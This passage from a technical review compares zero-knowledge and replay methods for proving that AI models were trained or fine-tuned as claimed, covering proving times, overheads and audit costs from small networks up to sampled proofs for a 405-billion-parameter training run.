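|---|---|---|---|
| 1, layer by layer | 49 s | 46 s | 750 kB |
| 1, layers stacked | 6.2 s | 6.3 s | 270 kB |
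| 4 | 1.9 s | 1.9 s | 120 kB |
| 16 | 0.84 s | 0.84 s | 61 kB |
| 64 | 0.85 s | 0.56 s | 30 kB |
| 1,024 | 0.86 s | 0.19 s | 8.7 kB |

The widely quoted time of less than a second is therefore an average per step. Proving a single step on its own takes 6.2 seconds. The average stops falling above 16 steps, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the GPU's limited memory, because the prover has to move data in and out during the proof. The prover must also keep the weights from every step in the group. At 4 bytes per weight, storing 10.5 million weights for each of 1,024 steps takes 43 gigabytes.

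Batch size hardly affected these times. A group of 1,024 steps took 0.85 seconds per step with batches of 16 images and 0.86 with batches of 64. Most of the proving time probably goes into the weights and their gradients, whose number doesn't depend on batch size. If so, larger batches would reduce the proving time per image, up to the point where the activations account for most of the work.

A training step on 64 images needs about 4 × 10⁹ operations, assuming six operations per parameter and image. The proving rate is therefore roughly 4.7 × 10⁹ operations per second when steps are proved in large groups and 6.5 × 10⁸ when a single step is proved. Proving is then about 2,000 and 15,000 times slower, respectively, than training on a GPU that sustains 10¹³ operations per second. As with Kaizen, the true slowdowns are probably smaller, because such a small network would not fully use the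 GPU.

Verification is slow by the standards of zero-knowledge proofs. Checking a step takes as long as proving it, because the verifier's work is mostly sequential and gains little from a GPU. The security analysis assumes a "semi-honest" verifier, who chooses the random numbers as the protocol prescribes but may try to learn something about the data. This suits a regulator who checks a run directly, but other outsiders would have to trust that the regulator and the developer did not agree on the random numbers beforehand. The standard remedy is to compute those numbers from a hash of the prover's earlier messages, so that the prover doesn't have to interact with a verifier and anyone can check the finished proof.

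### Why Kaizen takes a thousand times longer per step

Kaizen's 900 seconds per step are about 1,050 times zkDL's 0.86 seconds, for networks with nearly the same number of parameters. Three differences in what the systems prove, and on what hardware, account for the gap:

| Difference | Approximate factor |
|---|---|
| zkDL's time is an average over 1,024 steps, not the time for one step alone | 7 |
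| VGG-11 needs more arithmetic per step, even with a smaller batch | 4 |
| Everything else, including GPU against CPU and the cost of recursion | 40 |

The split between the last two rows is uncertain. zkDL's proving time barely changes with batch size, so it would be equally fair to use its smaller batch of 16 images in the comparison. VGG-11 then needs about 15 times as much arithmetic, which leaves a factor of only 10 for everything else. GPUs often speed up elliptic-curve arithmetic by that much or more over CPUs, so the published times are not clear evidence that either proof system is more efficient.

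The networks also differ in ways the operation count does not capture. VGG-11 includes pooling layers, which shrink an image by keeping the largest or average value in each small area. Choosing the largest value requires comparisons, which are as awkward in field arithmetic as ReLU. zkDL avoids them, and its stacking works best when many layers have the same shape. In VGG-11, the image gets smaller and the number of filters changes from layer to layer, so fewer operations would fit into one stack, although the same layer's operations from different training steps would still stack well.

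zkDL's speed comes at the verifier's expense. Scaling both results to a run of 100,000 steps gives:

| | zkDL, in groups of 1,024 steps | Kaizen |
|---|---|---|
| Proving time | 24 hours | 2.9 years |
| Verification time | 5.3 hours | 0.13 seconds |
| Data sent to the verifier | 870 MB | 1.63 MB |

For a single auditor with a GPU, five hours of checking is acceptable, and the day of proving matters much more than the size of the proof. Kaizen's short proof is more useful when many people want to check the same training run, or when the check has to run on a blockchain or a small device. A prover could also combine the two ideas by stacking steps within groups and linking the groups with recursion, so that it runs the recursion only once per group. Nobody appears to have published measurements of this combination for a network of this size.

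### ZkAudit and the price of precision

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues took a more conventional approach in ZkAudit, using the general-purpose proof system halo2. They extended earlier work on proving a network's forward pass to cover the backward pass and the weight update. Their models were several sizes of MobileNet v2, a compact image classifier, and a small recommender system trained on film ratings.

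The proving time depends strongly on the precision of the fixed-point numbers. For one training step on a single image with MobileNet v2, they measured:

| Scale | Proving time | Verification time |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 47.5 s | 10.0 ms |
| 8,192 | 87.8 s | 9.9 ms |
| 16,384 | 167.0 s | 9.9 ms |
| 32,768 | 328.3 s | 9.8 ms |

Each extra bit of precision nearly doubles the time, because it doubles the size of the lookup tables. Training needs that precision more than inference does. If the learning rate is 0.01 and a weight's gradient is also 0.01, the weight should move by 0.0001. At a scale of 4,096 this is 0.4 units, which rounds to zero, so the weight doesn't change. At 32,768 it is 3.3 units, which rounds to 3. Rounding to the nearest unit instead of always towards zero improved accuracy by up to 11%.

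If the images measured 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for this model, the forward pass takes about 6 × 10⁸ operations. At the lowest precision, the proving rate is then between 1.3 × 10⁷ and 3.8 × 10⁷ operations per second. The lower rate applies if the forward pass is nearly all of the work, and the higher rate applies if every layer trains. The proof of a frozen layer only has to cover its forward pass, so a developer can avoid a good deal of proving work by starting from a public model and training only its last layers.

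These rates are close to the estimates for Garg and colleagues and for Kaizen, although the three systems use different proof techniques. The agreement is partly a coincidence because the hardware differed, but training proofs without a GPU seem to typically handle tens of millions of operations per second.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that an audit costs as little as $10 for the recommender and $108 for an image classifier, based on Amazon's rental prices for the machines. These audits are cheap because the models and datasets are small. At 47.5 seconds per image, one pass over 50,000 images would take 27 days on a single machine. ZkAudit doesn't link its proofs recursively, so the number of proofs to check grows with the length of the run, though each check takes only 10 milliseconds.

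A dishonest developer could follow the stated training procedure exactly and still influence what a model learns by choosing the order of its training data, which a proof of correct arithmetic would miss. To prevent this, ZkAudit has the developer commit to the dataset before a public source of random numbers determines the order. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't help if the dataset itself contains harmful examples, and that the proof reveals the model's architecture.

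### The largest network so far

The record network size for proofs of full training has hardly increased since 2023. The largest network appears to be a 12-million-parameter recurrent network from 2025 that processes text one character at a time. Proving each iteration, including the forward pass, the backward pass and the update of all the weights, took 70.1 seconds. The proof is 165 kilobytes and takes 20 milliseconds to verify, regardless of the number of iterations.

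VeriDP, which Xia and colleagues include in their review, proves training for a model of similar size, with 11.2 million parameters. The training uses differential privacy, a method that limits how much any one training example can influence the model and adds random noise to hide the rest. A proof takes between 0.34 and 8.5 seconds per example on one CPU core, compared with about 56 seconds per image for Kaizen. But Xia and colleagues class VeriDP among proofs that certify a property of the training rather than every arithmetic operation. Here the property is that the developer limited each example's gradient and added the promised noise. They name memory as VeriDP's main constraint.

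Proofs for models of up to 13 billion parameters exist, but only for LoRA fine-tuning.

Proofs of full training have not reached even modest-sized language models because proving is too slow. The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million parameters and a typical pretraining batch of about half a million tokens, so one training step needs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations. Proving that step would take about 23 hours at zkDL's best rate and nine months at Kaizen's, not counting the attention and normalization operations, which neither test network contains.

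Srivastava and colleagues verified the training of larger networks by repeating it instead of generating a cryptographic proof. An auditor reruns the job and compares hashes of the saved weights with the developer's. If they differ, a binary search finds the step where the two runs diverged. The hashes normally differ between types of GPU even when the developer trained as claimed, because the GPUs add numbers in different orders and round differently. To prevent this, both sides compute in higher precision than the model needs and then round, and the developer records which way it rounded borderline values so the auditor can match it. The weights were identical on three types of GPU for full training of ResNet-50, with 23 million parameters, and for fine-tuning GPT-2, with 117 million by their count. The auditor needs the training data and enough computing power to repeat the run, so the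 method lacks the privacy and quick verification of a zero-knowledge proof.

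## Proving LoRA fine-tuning steps on models of up to 13 billion parameters

The largest language models in any published proof of training have 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as many as the networks in proofs of full training. The proofs for these larger models cover LoRA fine-tuning, which keeps nearly all of the parameters frozen. *VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that proving one step on one text takes 122 to 249 seconds on a single A100 GPU, plus several minutes of preparation for each base model. It does not prove a complete fine-tuning run. It is unclear whether the published times cover all of a model's layers or only one, which would change the proving rate by a factor of up to 40.

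### What VeriLoRA proves for one batch

VeriLoRA adds LoRA matrices in only one place in each layer, the value matrix of the attention mechanism. Attention lets each token draw on the tokens before it, and the value matrix W determines what information a token passes on. W stays frozen, and training changes two thin matrices A and B beside it:

W′ = W + B × A

G_B = G_W′ × Aᵀ

G_A = Bᵀ × G_W′

A_new = A − η × G_A, and likewise for B

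G is a gradient and η is the learning rate, as in the equations for Kaizen. The gradient has to pass back through every frozen layer to reach the adapters in the early ones, so the proof covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the adapter update. The update is tiny, and proving it takes less than about 0.2 seconds.

Sumcheck handles the matrix products. Lookup tables handle the rest, including softmax, which turns attention scores into weights that add up to 1. Softmax needs exponentials over such a wide range that a single table would be impossibly large. VeriLoRA therefore splits each exponent into digits. In decimal digits, for example:

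e^(−3.47) = e^(−3) × e^(−0.4) × e^(−0.07)

Three tables of ten entries then replace one table of a thousand. The real system uses five tables of 65,536 entries each. Each input to the SwiGLU activation function needs three lookups. One checks the function's value, and the other two check that the prover rounded the input correctly.

The published description contains no protocol for the square root and division in LayerNorm, which rescales the inputs of each part of a layer. The pseudocode also includes no proof of the loss or of how the developer picked the batch. The code may fill some of these gaps, but an outsider would need to check. The update rule is plain gradient descent, whereas most fine-tuning uses the Adam optimizer. Supporting Adam would probably add little overhead, because it would apply only to the adapters.

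Liao and colleagues do not state the rank of the adapters, so the number of trained parameters can only be estimated. Llama 2 13B has 40 layers and a hidden size of 5,120, which gives 2 × 5,120 × 40 = 409,600 trained parameters per unit of rank. A rank of 16, for example, would give 6.6 million trained parameters, or 0.05% of the model. The proof for the 13-billion-parameter model may therefore cover updates to fewer weights than zkDL's proof for a network of 10.5 million parameters.

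### One commitment for many steps

Before the first step, the prover commits to the base model:

| Model | Time to commit | Size of commitments | Verification of one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 156 s | 136 MB | 1.9 s |
| OPT 6.7B | 285 s | 165 MB | 2.0 s |
| Llama 2 7B | 232 s | 183 MB | 2.2 s |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 299 s | 228 MB | 3.0 s |
| Llama 2 13B | 304 s | 225 MB | 3.5 s |
| OPT 13B | 554 s | 233 MB | 3.7 s |

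For OPT 13B, the slowest model, the prover takes 554 seconds to commit to the base weights and then 249 seconds to prove the first step. The base weights are frozen, so the prover can reuse the commitment, which adds only about half a second per step when spread over 1,000 steps. If the prover made a new commitment for every step, each step would take about three times as long. For an openly available base model, different developers could share one commitment, and an outsider could recompute it to confirm which model they started from.

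This saving depends on what the 156 to 554 seconds cover, which the two versions of the paper describe differently. The earlier version, *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), attributes the time to commitments for intermediate computations, which the prover would have to repeat at every step. The 2026 version gives the same numbers but attributes them to commitments for the model's weights. The newer wording is more plausible because Xia and colleagues describe such provers as committing to fixed weights once and proving each step separately.

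### The same prover at three text lengths

Liao and colleagues used one text per step and did not state its length. Xia and colleagues later timed the public code at fixed lengths, on a server with the same type of GPU. Their study is not fully independent, because Taotao Wang is an author of both papers. The figures are medians of three runs:

| Model and tokens | Proving time | Verification time | Verification as a share of proving | Peak GPU memory |
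|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 64 | 38.0 s | 11.6 s | 31% | 13.6 GB |
| 7B, 512 | 76.1 s | 17.7 s | 23% | 18.5 GB |
| 7B, 2,048 | 253 s | 39.7 s | 16% | 39.9 GB |
| 13B, 64 | 44.7 s | 12.8 s | 29% | 20.6 GB |
| 13B, 512 | 94.8 s | 20.2 s | 21% | 27.2 GB |
| 13B, 2,048 | 327 s | 46.9 s | 14% | 56.2 GB |

The proving times are in the same range as the original ones, but even the shortest verification time is about five times what Liao and colleagues report for Llama 2 7B. Neither paper explains the difference.

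By either measurement, checking the proof takes longer than repeating the step. Liao and colleagues timed the plain step at 0.89 seconds for the 3-billion-parameter model, and verifying its proof took 1.87 seconds. The benefit of the proof is privacy, because an outsider can check the step without seeing the weights and the data. An outsider who was allowed to see them would do better to rerun the training.

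The memory column shows that the largest configuration is too big for a 40-gigabyte card. The prover's own count for that step is 45.0 gigabytes, and the table gives the higher figure from external monitoring. Liao and colleagues also report 2.9 terabytes for a step on Llama 2 7B, which is the total memory the prover allocates over the whole step. The prover works through the layers one after another and reuses the same memory, so the peak stays below 80 gigabytes.

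### Three different slowdown factors

The times Liao and colleagues report imply that their prover is slower than the plain fine-tuning step by a smaller factor than the "about three orders of magnitude" they describe. They state both times exactly only for the 3-billion-parameter model, where the proof took 121.93 seconds and the plain step 0.89, a factor of 137. For Llama 2 7B, the proof took at most 249 seconds and the plain step 1.12, a factor of at most 223.

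The low factors come partly from a slow baseline. An A100 sustaining 140 trillion operations per second (45% of its peak) would finish a 7-billion-parameter LoRA step on 2,048 tokens in 0.4 seconds. Shorter texts would take less time.

The much higher factors that Xia and colleagues report for the 7-billion-parameter model use 16-bit PyTorch on the same GPU as the baseline. Dividing each proving time by its factor gives the plain step they must have measured:

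| Tokens | Slowdown factor | Implied plain step |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 5,000 | 7.6 ms |
| 512 | 9,000 | 8.5 ms |
| 2,048 | 11,100 | 23 ms |

The earlier operation count showed that 23 milliseconds is too short for a full step. So is 7.6 milliseconds, because the model's weights take up about 14 gigabytes and a training step has to read them at least twice, once forward and once backward. At the A100's 2 terabytes per second, this alone takes 14 milliseconds. The baseline therefore cannot cover the whole model. It could be the time for a single layer, which has about 1/32 of the arithmetic. Finishing one layer in 23 milliseconds would mean that the GPU ran at a quarter of its peak speed.

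### The proving rate, and whether it covers the whole model

If the 327 seconds for the 13-billion-parameter step cover all its layers, the proving rate is:

4 × 13 billion × 2,048 / 327 s ≈ 3.3 × 10¹¹ operations per second

The A100's peak speed is about 950 times this rate, and a more realistic speed of 140 trillion operations per second is about 430 times as high. This rate would still be about 70 times zkDL's best rate on the same type of GPU.

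Rates are much lower for short texts because part of the proving time does not depend on text length. At 64 tokens, the same model reaches 7.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per second.

But the proof, like the baseline, may cover only one layer. The best evidence is the time the prover spends opening its commitments to the frozen weights, about 11.5 seconds for the 7-billion-parameter model. Xia and colleagues also timed zkLLM, an inference prover that uses the same curve and style of commitment. It needed about 12 seconds for all its openings in a single layer of a model of that size. If VeriLoRA's 11.5 seconds cover all 32 layers, it opens weights roughly 30 times faster than zkLLM, and neither paper describes an improvement that would explain this.

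There is evidence for the other reading too. Xia and colleagues say explicitly that their zkLLM times are per layer, but describe the VeriLoRA times as a fine-tuning step. In the original paper, the memory totals come to between 92 and 98 gigabytes per layer for all six models, so at least those totals include every layer. The two readings lead to very different results for the 13-billion-parameter step:

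| | Proof covers the whole model | Proof covers one of 40 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prove the full step | 327 s | 3.6 hours |
| Proving rate (operations per second) | 3.3 × 10¹¹ | 8 × 10⁹ |
| Slowdown against 140 trillion operations per second | 430 | 17,000 |

The rate of 3 × 10¹¹ is therefore best treated as an upper estimate. The slowdown limit of about 1,400 for the 7-billion-parameter step also assumes that the proof covers the whole model. If the proof and baseline both cover one layer, the published factor of 11,100 is a fair comparison.

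Even at the higher rate, a modest fine-tuning run takes a long time to prove. If a developer trains the 13-billion-parameter model for 1,000 steps, with 16 texts of 2,048 tokens in each batch, the proof takes one A100 about 61 days at 327 seconds per text. As with Kaizen, several machines could share the work if the developer saves the trained weights after each step. At rank 16, these are only about 13 megabytes of adapters per step. With 61 GPUs, the proof would take about a day.

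Unlike Kaizen, VeriLoRA does not combine the proofs of different steps into one. Checking the run at 46.9 seconds per text would take almost nine days on one machine.

### The faster claim in Verifiable Fine-Tuning

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (October 2025) reports taking 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove a LoRA step at 2,048 tokens with adapters of rank 8 or 16. That is about a tenth of the VeriLoRA times at that length. The proofs of all steps are folded into a single proof of 4 to 6 megabytes that a verifier can check in less than 200 milliseconds. The design also covers a version of the Adam optimizer, the choice of batches, and a commitment to the data, its licences and its preprocessing. According to the abstract, approximations that make the computation easier to prove raise the model's perplexity, a measure of its prediction error, by 2% to 3%.

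The abstract doesn't name the base model or give its size, and Xia and colleagues list the size as not reported, so the proving rate is unknown. They list the hardware as two to four 80-gigabyte GPUs. If the proof of the 7-billion-parameter VeriLoRA step is counted as covering the whole model, and each GPU proved operations as fast as the A100 did for that step, the reported times would fit a base model of roughly 1 to 3.5 billion parameters. A smaller model on more GPUs could explain the whole difference in time, so the result is not evidence of a faster method.

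### Where the prover's time goes

For the 7-billion-parameter step, the shares that Xia and colleagues report translate into these times:

| Part of the proof | 64 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Opening commitments to the frozen weights | 11.5 s | 11.5 s |
| Opening commitments to intermediate values | 6.2 s | 54.6 s |
| Computing the witness | 1.4 s | 40 s |
| Lookups, sumcheck and everything else | 19 s | 147 s |
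| Total | 38 s | 253 s |

The time to open the frozen weights varied by less than 1% across all text lengths. It made up 30% of the proving time at 64 tokens but under 5% at 2,048. Proving longer texts, or several texts together, therefore spreads this time over more training data.

The witness grows fastest with sequence length, because attention compares every token with every other. Doubling the number of tokens quadruples the number of attention scores, and the prover has to account for each one.

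Lookups take between 27% and 39% of the time at every length. Some of this work looks avoidable, because VeriLoRA, as published, uses a lookup to prove that one matrix is the transpose of another. Sumcheck can prove this with almost no extra work. In the two-by-two example, a matrix and its transpose have the same merged value if the random numbers for the rows are swapped with those for the columns.

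Removing all lookups would cut proving time by at most 39%, and removing any other single part would not save much more. At 2,048 tokens, eliminating every opening would cut proving time by about 26%. If the developer trained the model in integers that the proof could use directly, training would produce the witness as a by-product, but this would save only 16% to 19% of proving time at that length.

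### What better software and new hardware could remove

Xia and colleagues tested four software improvements on zkLLM, with one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model and 1,024 tokens:

| Change | Effect on proving time |
|---|---|
| Keep the prover running between stages | −2.3 s |
| Use a standard faster method (Pippenger's) for elliptic-curve sums | +1.3 s |
| Keep values as integers while computing the witness | +2.2 s |
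| Keep intermediate values on the GPU instead of on disk | −1.3 s |

Together, the optimizations reduced the time from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds. Applying only the two that helped would save 3.6 seconds, or 12%, if their effects are independent. The integer change saved time on a different server, so the result depends on the machine. The effect on VeriLoRA might differ, but the test suggests that standard optimizations alone will not make such provers ten times faster.

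The test also revealed a flaw in the zkLLM code. The proof still verified after someone changed the weights, because the code did not tie them to the claim being proved. The published timings may therefore be lower than those of a complete system.

A newer GPU may help less than its AI performance suggests, because these provers don't use the 16-bit matrix units. Xia and colleagues measured a limit of about 9.7 trillion integer instructions per second on the unit provers use. Multiplying two 256-bit numbers in 32-bit pieces takes 8 × 8 = 64 small products, and reducing the result modulo the prime takes about as many again. The GPU can therefore do at most about 75 billion such multiplications per second, compared with 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second on its matrix units. Sumcheck already runs at this instruction limit. Lookups use at most 5% of the memory bandwidth and spend much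 of their time waiting for threads to synchronize, so faster memory would not speed them up.

Specialized hardware speeds up single operations much more than whole proofs. One GPU system that Xia and colleagues review made sumcheck 8 times faster but the complete proof only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster. A design for reconfigurable chips made proofs for one type of commitment up to 65 times faster, but a full proof only 3.9 times faster.

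The most promising result for existing hardware is TensorZKP, which uses the GPU's matrix units for proof arithmetic and reports a 36-fold speedup over ordinary GPU code. If that speedup applied to the entire 327-second step, the step would take about 9 seconds. But TensorZKP uses a different proof system and commitment scheme, so VeriLoRA would need a redesigned prover to benefit from it.

Reported gains from dedicated chip designs range from several hundred to more than a thousand times, mostly compared with CPUs. Two designs were also compared with GPUs, with reported gains of 12 and 46 times. Only three of the twenty accelerators in the review were tested on neural networks, all convolutional, and none was designed around lookups. A gain of ten times or more over VeriLoRA therefore seems possible with a new proof system and hardware designed for it, but nobody has demonstrated this on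 a language model's training step.

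## Proofs that check less than every training step

Proving every step of a large training run would take far too long, so some designs prove a weaker statement. An outcome proof shows that the finished weights reach a stated score on test text. Producing one for a 13-billion-parameter model on 512 tokens takes an estimated 131 seconds, but the proof doesn't show how the developer trained the weights. In a sampled-step protocol, the trainer commits to intermediate values throughout the run and proves only the few that an auditor picks. One such protocol would slow the training of a 405-billion-parameter model by an estimated 2% to 10%. Nobody has built it, and a single altered step would almost certainly escape the checks it allows for.

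### Proving a score

*zkLLMPoT*, from October 2026, describes an outcome proof in four steps:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the loss on next-token prediction, and a range of acceptable values.
2. The trainer publishes a commitment to the weights.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test sequences.
4. The trainer runs the model on them, reports the score and proves that the committed weights produce it.

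This order prevents the trainer from tuning the model to the test. The proof covers one forward pass, so its overhead does not depend on how long training lasted. The auditor can also choose other measures, such as the loss on a particular text. A very low loss suggests that the model has memorized the text.

| Model | Committing to the weights | Proving 512 tokens | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
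| Llama, 1.1B | 138 s | 53.2 s | 0.42 s |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3B | 171 s | 41.0 s | 0.41 s |
| OPT, 1.3B | 175 s | 58.8 s | 0.43 s |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 206 s | 42.4 s | 0.42 s |
| Largest model, 13B | about 27 to 31 min | 131 s | under 0.5 s |

The commitment time for the largest model is calculated from the reported rate of 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters. The trainer makes this commitment once per model and can reuse it in later audits.

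The proving times are sums of operator benchmarks on synthetic data, not timings of complete proofs. In the comparison across model sizes, which includes the 13-billion-parameter result, the times for softmax and other non-linear functions are interpolated between measured sizes. Softmax takes 56% to 64% of the proving time for the four smaller models, so an error in its estimated time would noticeably affect the total.

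Softmax also explains why proving time grows so slowly with model size. The time needed to prove softmax depends on the number of attention scores, which grows only indirectly with the number of parameters. The largest model tested has 104 times as many parameters as the smallest but takes only 8.3 times as long to prove. Longer texts would greatly increase the proving time, because 2,048 tokens produce 16 times as many scores as 512. At that length, softmax alone could take about nine minutes for OPT 1.3B.

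A score on 512 tokens is also noisy. If the loss varies between tokens with a standard deviation of 2.5, the average over 512 tokens has a standard error of about 0.11, while the paper's examples of fine-tuning gains are around 0.3. To reduce the standard error to 0.01, the auditor would need about 62,500 tokens, or 122 proofs, which would take more than four hours to generate for the 13-billion-parameter model.

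### What a score leaves out

The outcome proof cannot support a claim about the training run itself, because it would still pass if the developer had trained on forbidden data, used ten times the declared computation or copied the weights from a competitor. The paper warns against treating the certificate as a guarantee of a model's origin or safety.

An outcome proof is also better at showing that a model performs well than that it is harmless. A developer who wants to hide a capability can commit to a deliberately weakened model and deploy a different one, so the auditor would need a way to check that the deployed model is the committed one. A smaller problem is that the prover works on a copy of the weights rounded to integers, so the proven score applies only to that copy.

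*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) also avoids proving every iteration. As the title indicates, it bases the proof on how close the trained model is to an optimum. This would be hard to apply to a large language model, because developers normally stop training well before the loss reaches a minimum, and nobody knows where the best minimum is.

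### Forward-pass provers and the claim of 53 tokens per second

An outcome proof uses the same techniques as a proof of inference, which shows that committed weights produced a particular output. In 2024, zkLLM brought such proofs to models of 13 billion parameters. According to Xia and colleagues, a pass over 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds on an A100. Counting two operations per parameter and token, the proving rates of this and later systems are:

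| Prover | Model and hardware | Reported speed | Operations proved per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124M, CPU server | 174 tokens per minute | 7 × 10⁸ |
| zkLLM | 13B, one A100 | 2,048 tokens in 803 s | 6.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| zkLLMPoT | 13B, one A100 | 512 tokens in 131 s | 1.0 × 10¹¹ |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B, one H100 | 53 tokens per second | 3.3 × 10¹² |

VeriLoRA's published times could cover one layer or the whole model, which would give a rate of 8 × 10⁹ or 3.3 × 10¹¹. The rates of zkLLM and zkLLMPoT lie between these two, so they cannot be used to tell which is correct.

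The system in the last row is about 50 times faster than zkLLM. Xia and colleagues trace the figure to *Proving LLMs at scale*, a 2026 blog post by the vendor, Attestable, and note that it has not been peer reviewed. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an article about the product's launch, Attestable measured a single sequence of 16,000 tokens, labels its results as alpha and rounds the numbers in matrix products to integers. Attestable has not named its proof system, and as of 12 August it had published nothing that would let outsiders repeat the test.

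Proving 53 tokens per second may be possible. At that speed, a sequence of 16,384 tokens takes about five minutes to prove. The plain forward pass needs 10¹⁵ operations, which take 2.5 seconds on a GPU sustaining 400 trillion per second, so proving would be about 120 times slower. Integer matrix products might let a prover use the GPU's fast matrix units, and TensorZKP reported a 36-fold gain from using them. But the company has not described its proof system, so outsiders cannot tell whether the proofs are sound.

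Even if the claim is correct, it covers only the forward pass, which is a third of the arithmetic in a training step, and leaves out the gradients and the weight update. Proofs of inference also do not establish how much computation a model really uses. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which a provider keeps the declared architecture and parameter count but chooses weights that make the calculation equivalent to that of a much smaller model. The proof still verifies, so an auditor cannot infer from a proven model's size that its developer did a correspondingly large training run.

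### Committing to every step and proving a sample

The other approach is to prove randomly chosen iterations of the training run. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* attributes this idea to two earlier systems, zkMLaaS and VeriML. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang adapt it to pretraining on thousands of GPUs in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026). Xia and colleagues cite this paper under a more cautious title, *Proposals and challenges for zero-knowledge verification of frontier AI training*, so there may be a later version. The figures here are from the June 2026 version.

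The protocol relies on Merkle trees. To build one, the trainer hashes small blocks of data, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. Anyone who has the root can later check one value with a short list of hashes, without seeing the rest. The protocol works as follows:

1. Before training, the trainer publishes a hash that fixes the training specification, the dataset and the starting weights. The specification lists every operation in a training step and remains private.
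2. At the start, the trainer proves one step on examples that the auditor picks at random from the committed dataset.
3. During training, the GPUs compute Merkle roots for six sets of values in every layer, including the layer's input and output. The trainer publishes these roots in a chain.
4. Devices on the network cables, called taps, separately hash the traffic between servers. Their records make it harder for the trainer to invent a consistent history of a run that never took place.
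5. After the auditor has signed the chain and so frozen it, a secret random seed determines which steps, layers and values to check. The auditor committed to this seed before training and reveals it only now.
6. The trainer reloads the weights for each chosen step, reruns the calculation and proves that the sampled values match both the specification and the published roots.

The order of the fifth step is essential because a trainer who knew the seed in advance could cheat wherever the auditor would not check.

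The proof in the last step comes from a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs a program and proves that it ran correctly. The program is the same for every model and reads the private specification as an input. The auditor sees only a hash of the specification, so the architecture can stay confidential.

### Why this design samples matrix products

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove the floating-point calculation that the GPUs performed, whereas earlier training proofs cover a fixed-point version. They can't use the ordinary sumcheck method for matrix products, because the result of floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms. Sumcheck combines the terms in a different order from the GPU, so it would reject correct results. For example, in 32-bit floating point, adding 1 to 16,777,216 twice leaves it unchanged, because the next number the format can hold is 16,777,218.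 Adding the two 1s together first and then adding the 2 gives 16,777,218.

The virtual machine instead recomputes individual entries of a matrix product, rounding as the GPU does. In one layer of a 405-billion-parameter model, the product that forms the attention queries for 2,048 tokens has 33.6 million entries, of which the auditor picks 4,605. Each entry takes 16,384 multiply-add steps, and each step requires about 90 constraints, the elementary equations that a proof must satisfy. The sample therefore requires about 7 × 10⁹ constraints, compared with 5 × 10¹³ for the whole product.

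The figure of 90 constraints is an estimate, with a range of 50 to 150. The proof must also reproduce the exact order in which a GPU's matrix units add numbers, so each type of GPU needs its own version.

### Testing the estimate of 2% to 10%

The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B consists of three parts:

| Part | Estimated overhead | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the training exactly repeatable | 1.6% to 8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight H100s |
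| Hashing intermediate values | 0.5% to 1.5% | Target for an optimized program |
| Storing the weights of the last 100 steps, 81 TB | under 0.1% | Calculated |
| Total | about 2% to 10% | |

Training must be repeatable because the trainer has to reproduce the committed values bit for bit. GPUs normally add some numbers in whatever order their threads finish, and forcing a fixed order adds time, mostly in the backward pass of attention. The overhead was 1.6% with sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% with 4,096 and 8.2% with 8,192.

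Meta's layout for Llama 3 405B implies sequences of 8,192 tokens, which points to the upper end of this range. But attention is a smaller share of the arithmetic in a larger model. At that length, it adds about 16% to the arithmetic of the 7-billion-parameter model and about 4% to that of the 405-billion-parameter model, so the overhead from attention could be well below 8.2%.

The hashing figure is based on a program that does not exist yet. A simpler program adds 1.6% to 3.3%, which would raise the total to between 3% and 12%. In Meta's layout, each GPU would hash about 17 gigabytes per step, which looks manageable. At the 80 to 120 gigabytes per second that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume, this takes roughly 0.2 seconds of a 6-second step, and much of it can run alongside the training.

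Tensor parallelism is a larger omission. The measured runs spread the weights over GPUs without splitting individual matrix products, but Meta split each large matrix over eight GPUs. This requires all-reduces, which are not repeatable above 128 megabytes. The paper lists two settings that make them repeatable, and the better one loses 64% of the bandwidth.

For one sequence of 8,192 tokens, each all-reduce carries 268 megabytes and takes about 1 millisecond longer at the lower bandwidth. Each GPU takes part in around 500 of them per step, so the added time is about 0.5 seconds, or 8% of the step, if none of it overlaps with other work. This is within the 6% to 10% that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues mention as possible, although they argue that overlap would probably hide most of it. They propose a custom all-reduce to remove the penalty. Until someone builds it, this layout could have an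 overhead of 10% to 20%.

The 81 terabytes of storage are modest for such a cluster, but they hold the weights from only 100 steps. At 6 seconds per step, the trainer deletes each set of weights after ten minutes. The auditor must either choose what to check within that time or rely on the trainer to replay the run from an older checkpoint. Keeping the weights from all roughly 950,000 steps would take about 770,000 terabytes.

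### What the sampled proofs cost

The auditor's checks come on top of this overhead. For a run of 100,000 steps, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest this mixture, with GPUs at $2 per hour:

| What each proof covers | Number of proofs | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 10,000 | $12 | $120,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 500 | $60 | $30,000 |
| Six consecutive layers | 100 | $360 | $36,000 |
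| All 126 layers, forward and backward | 10 | $14,000 | $140,000 |

The total of $326,000 is 0.33% of a $100 million training budget. This estimate assumes that each GPU can prove a million constraints per second, which the paper says may be optimistic for this kind of calculation. At that speed, proving all 126 layers would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours.

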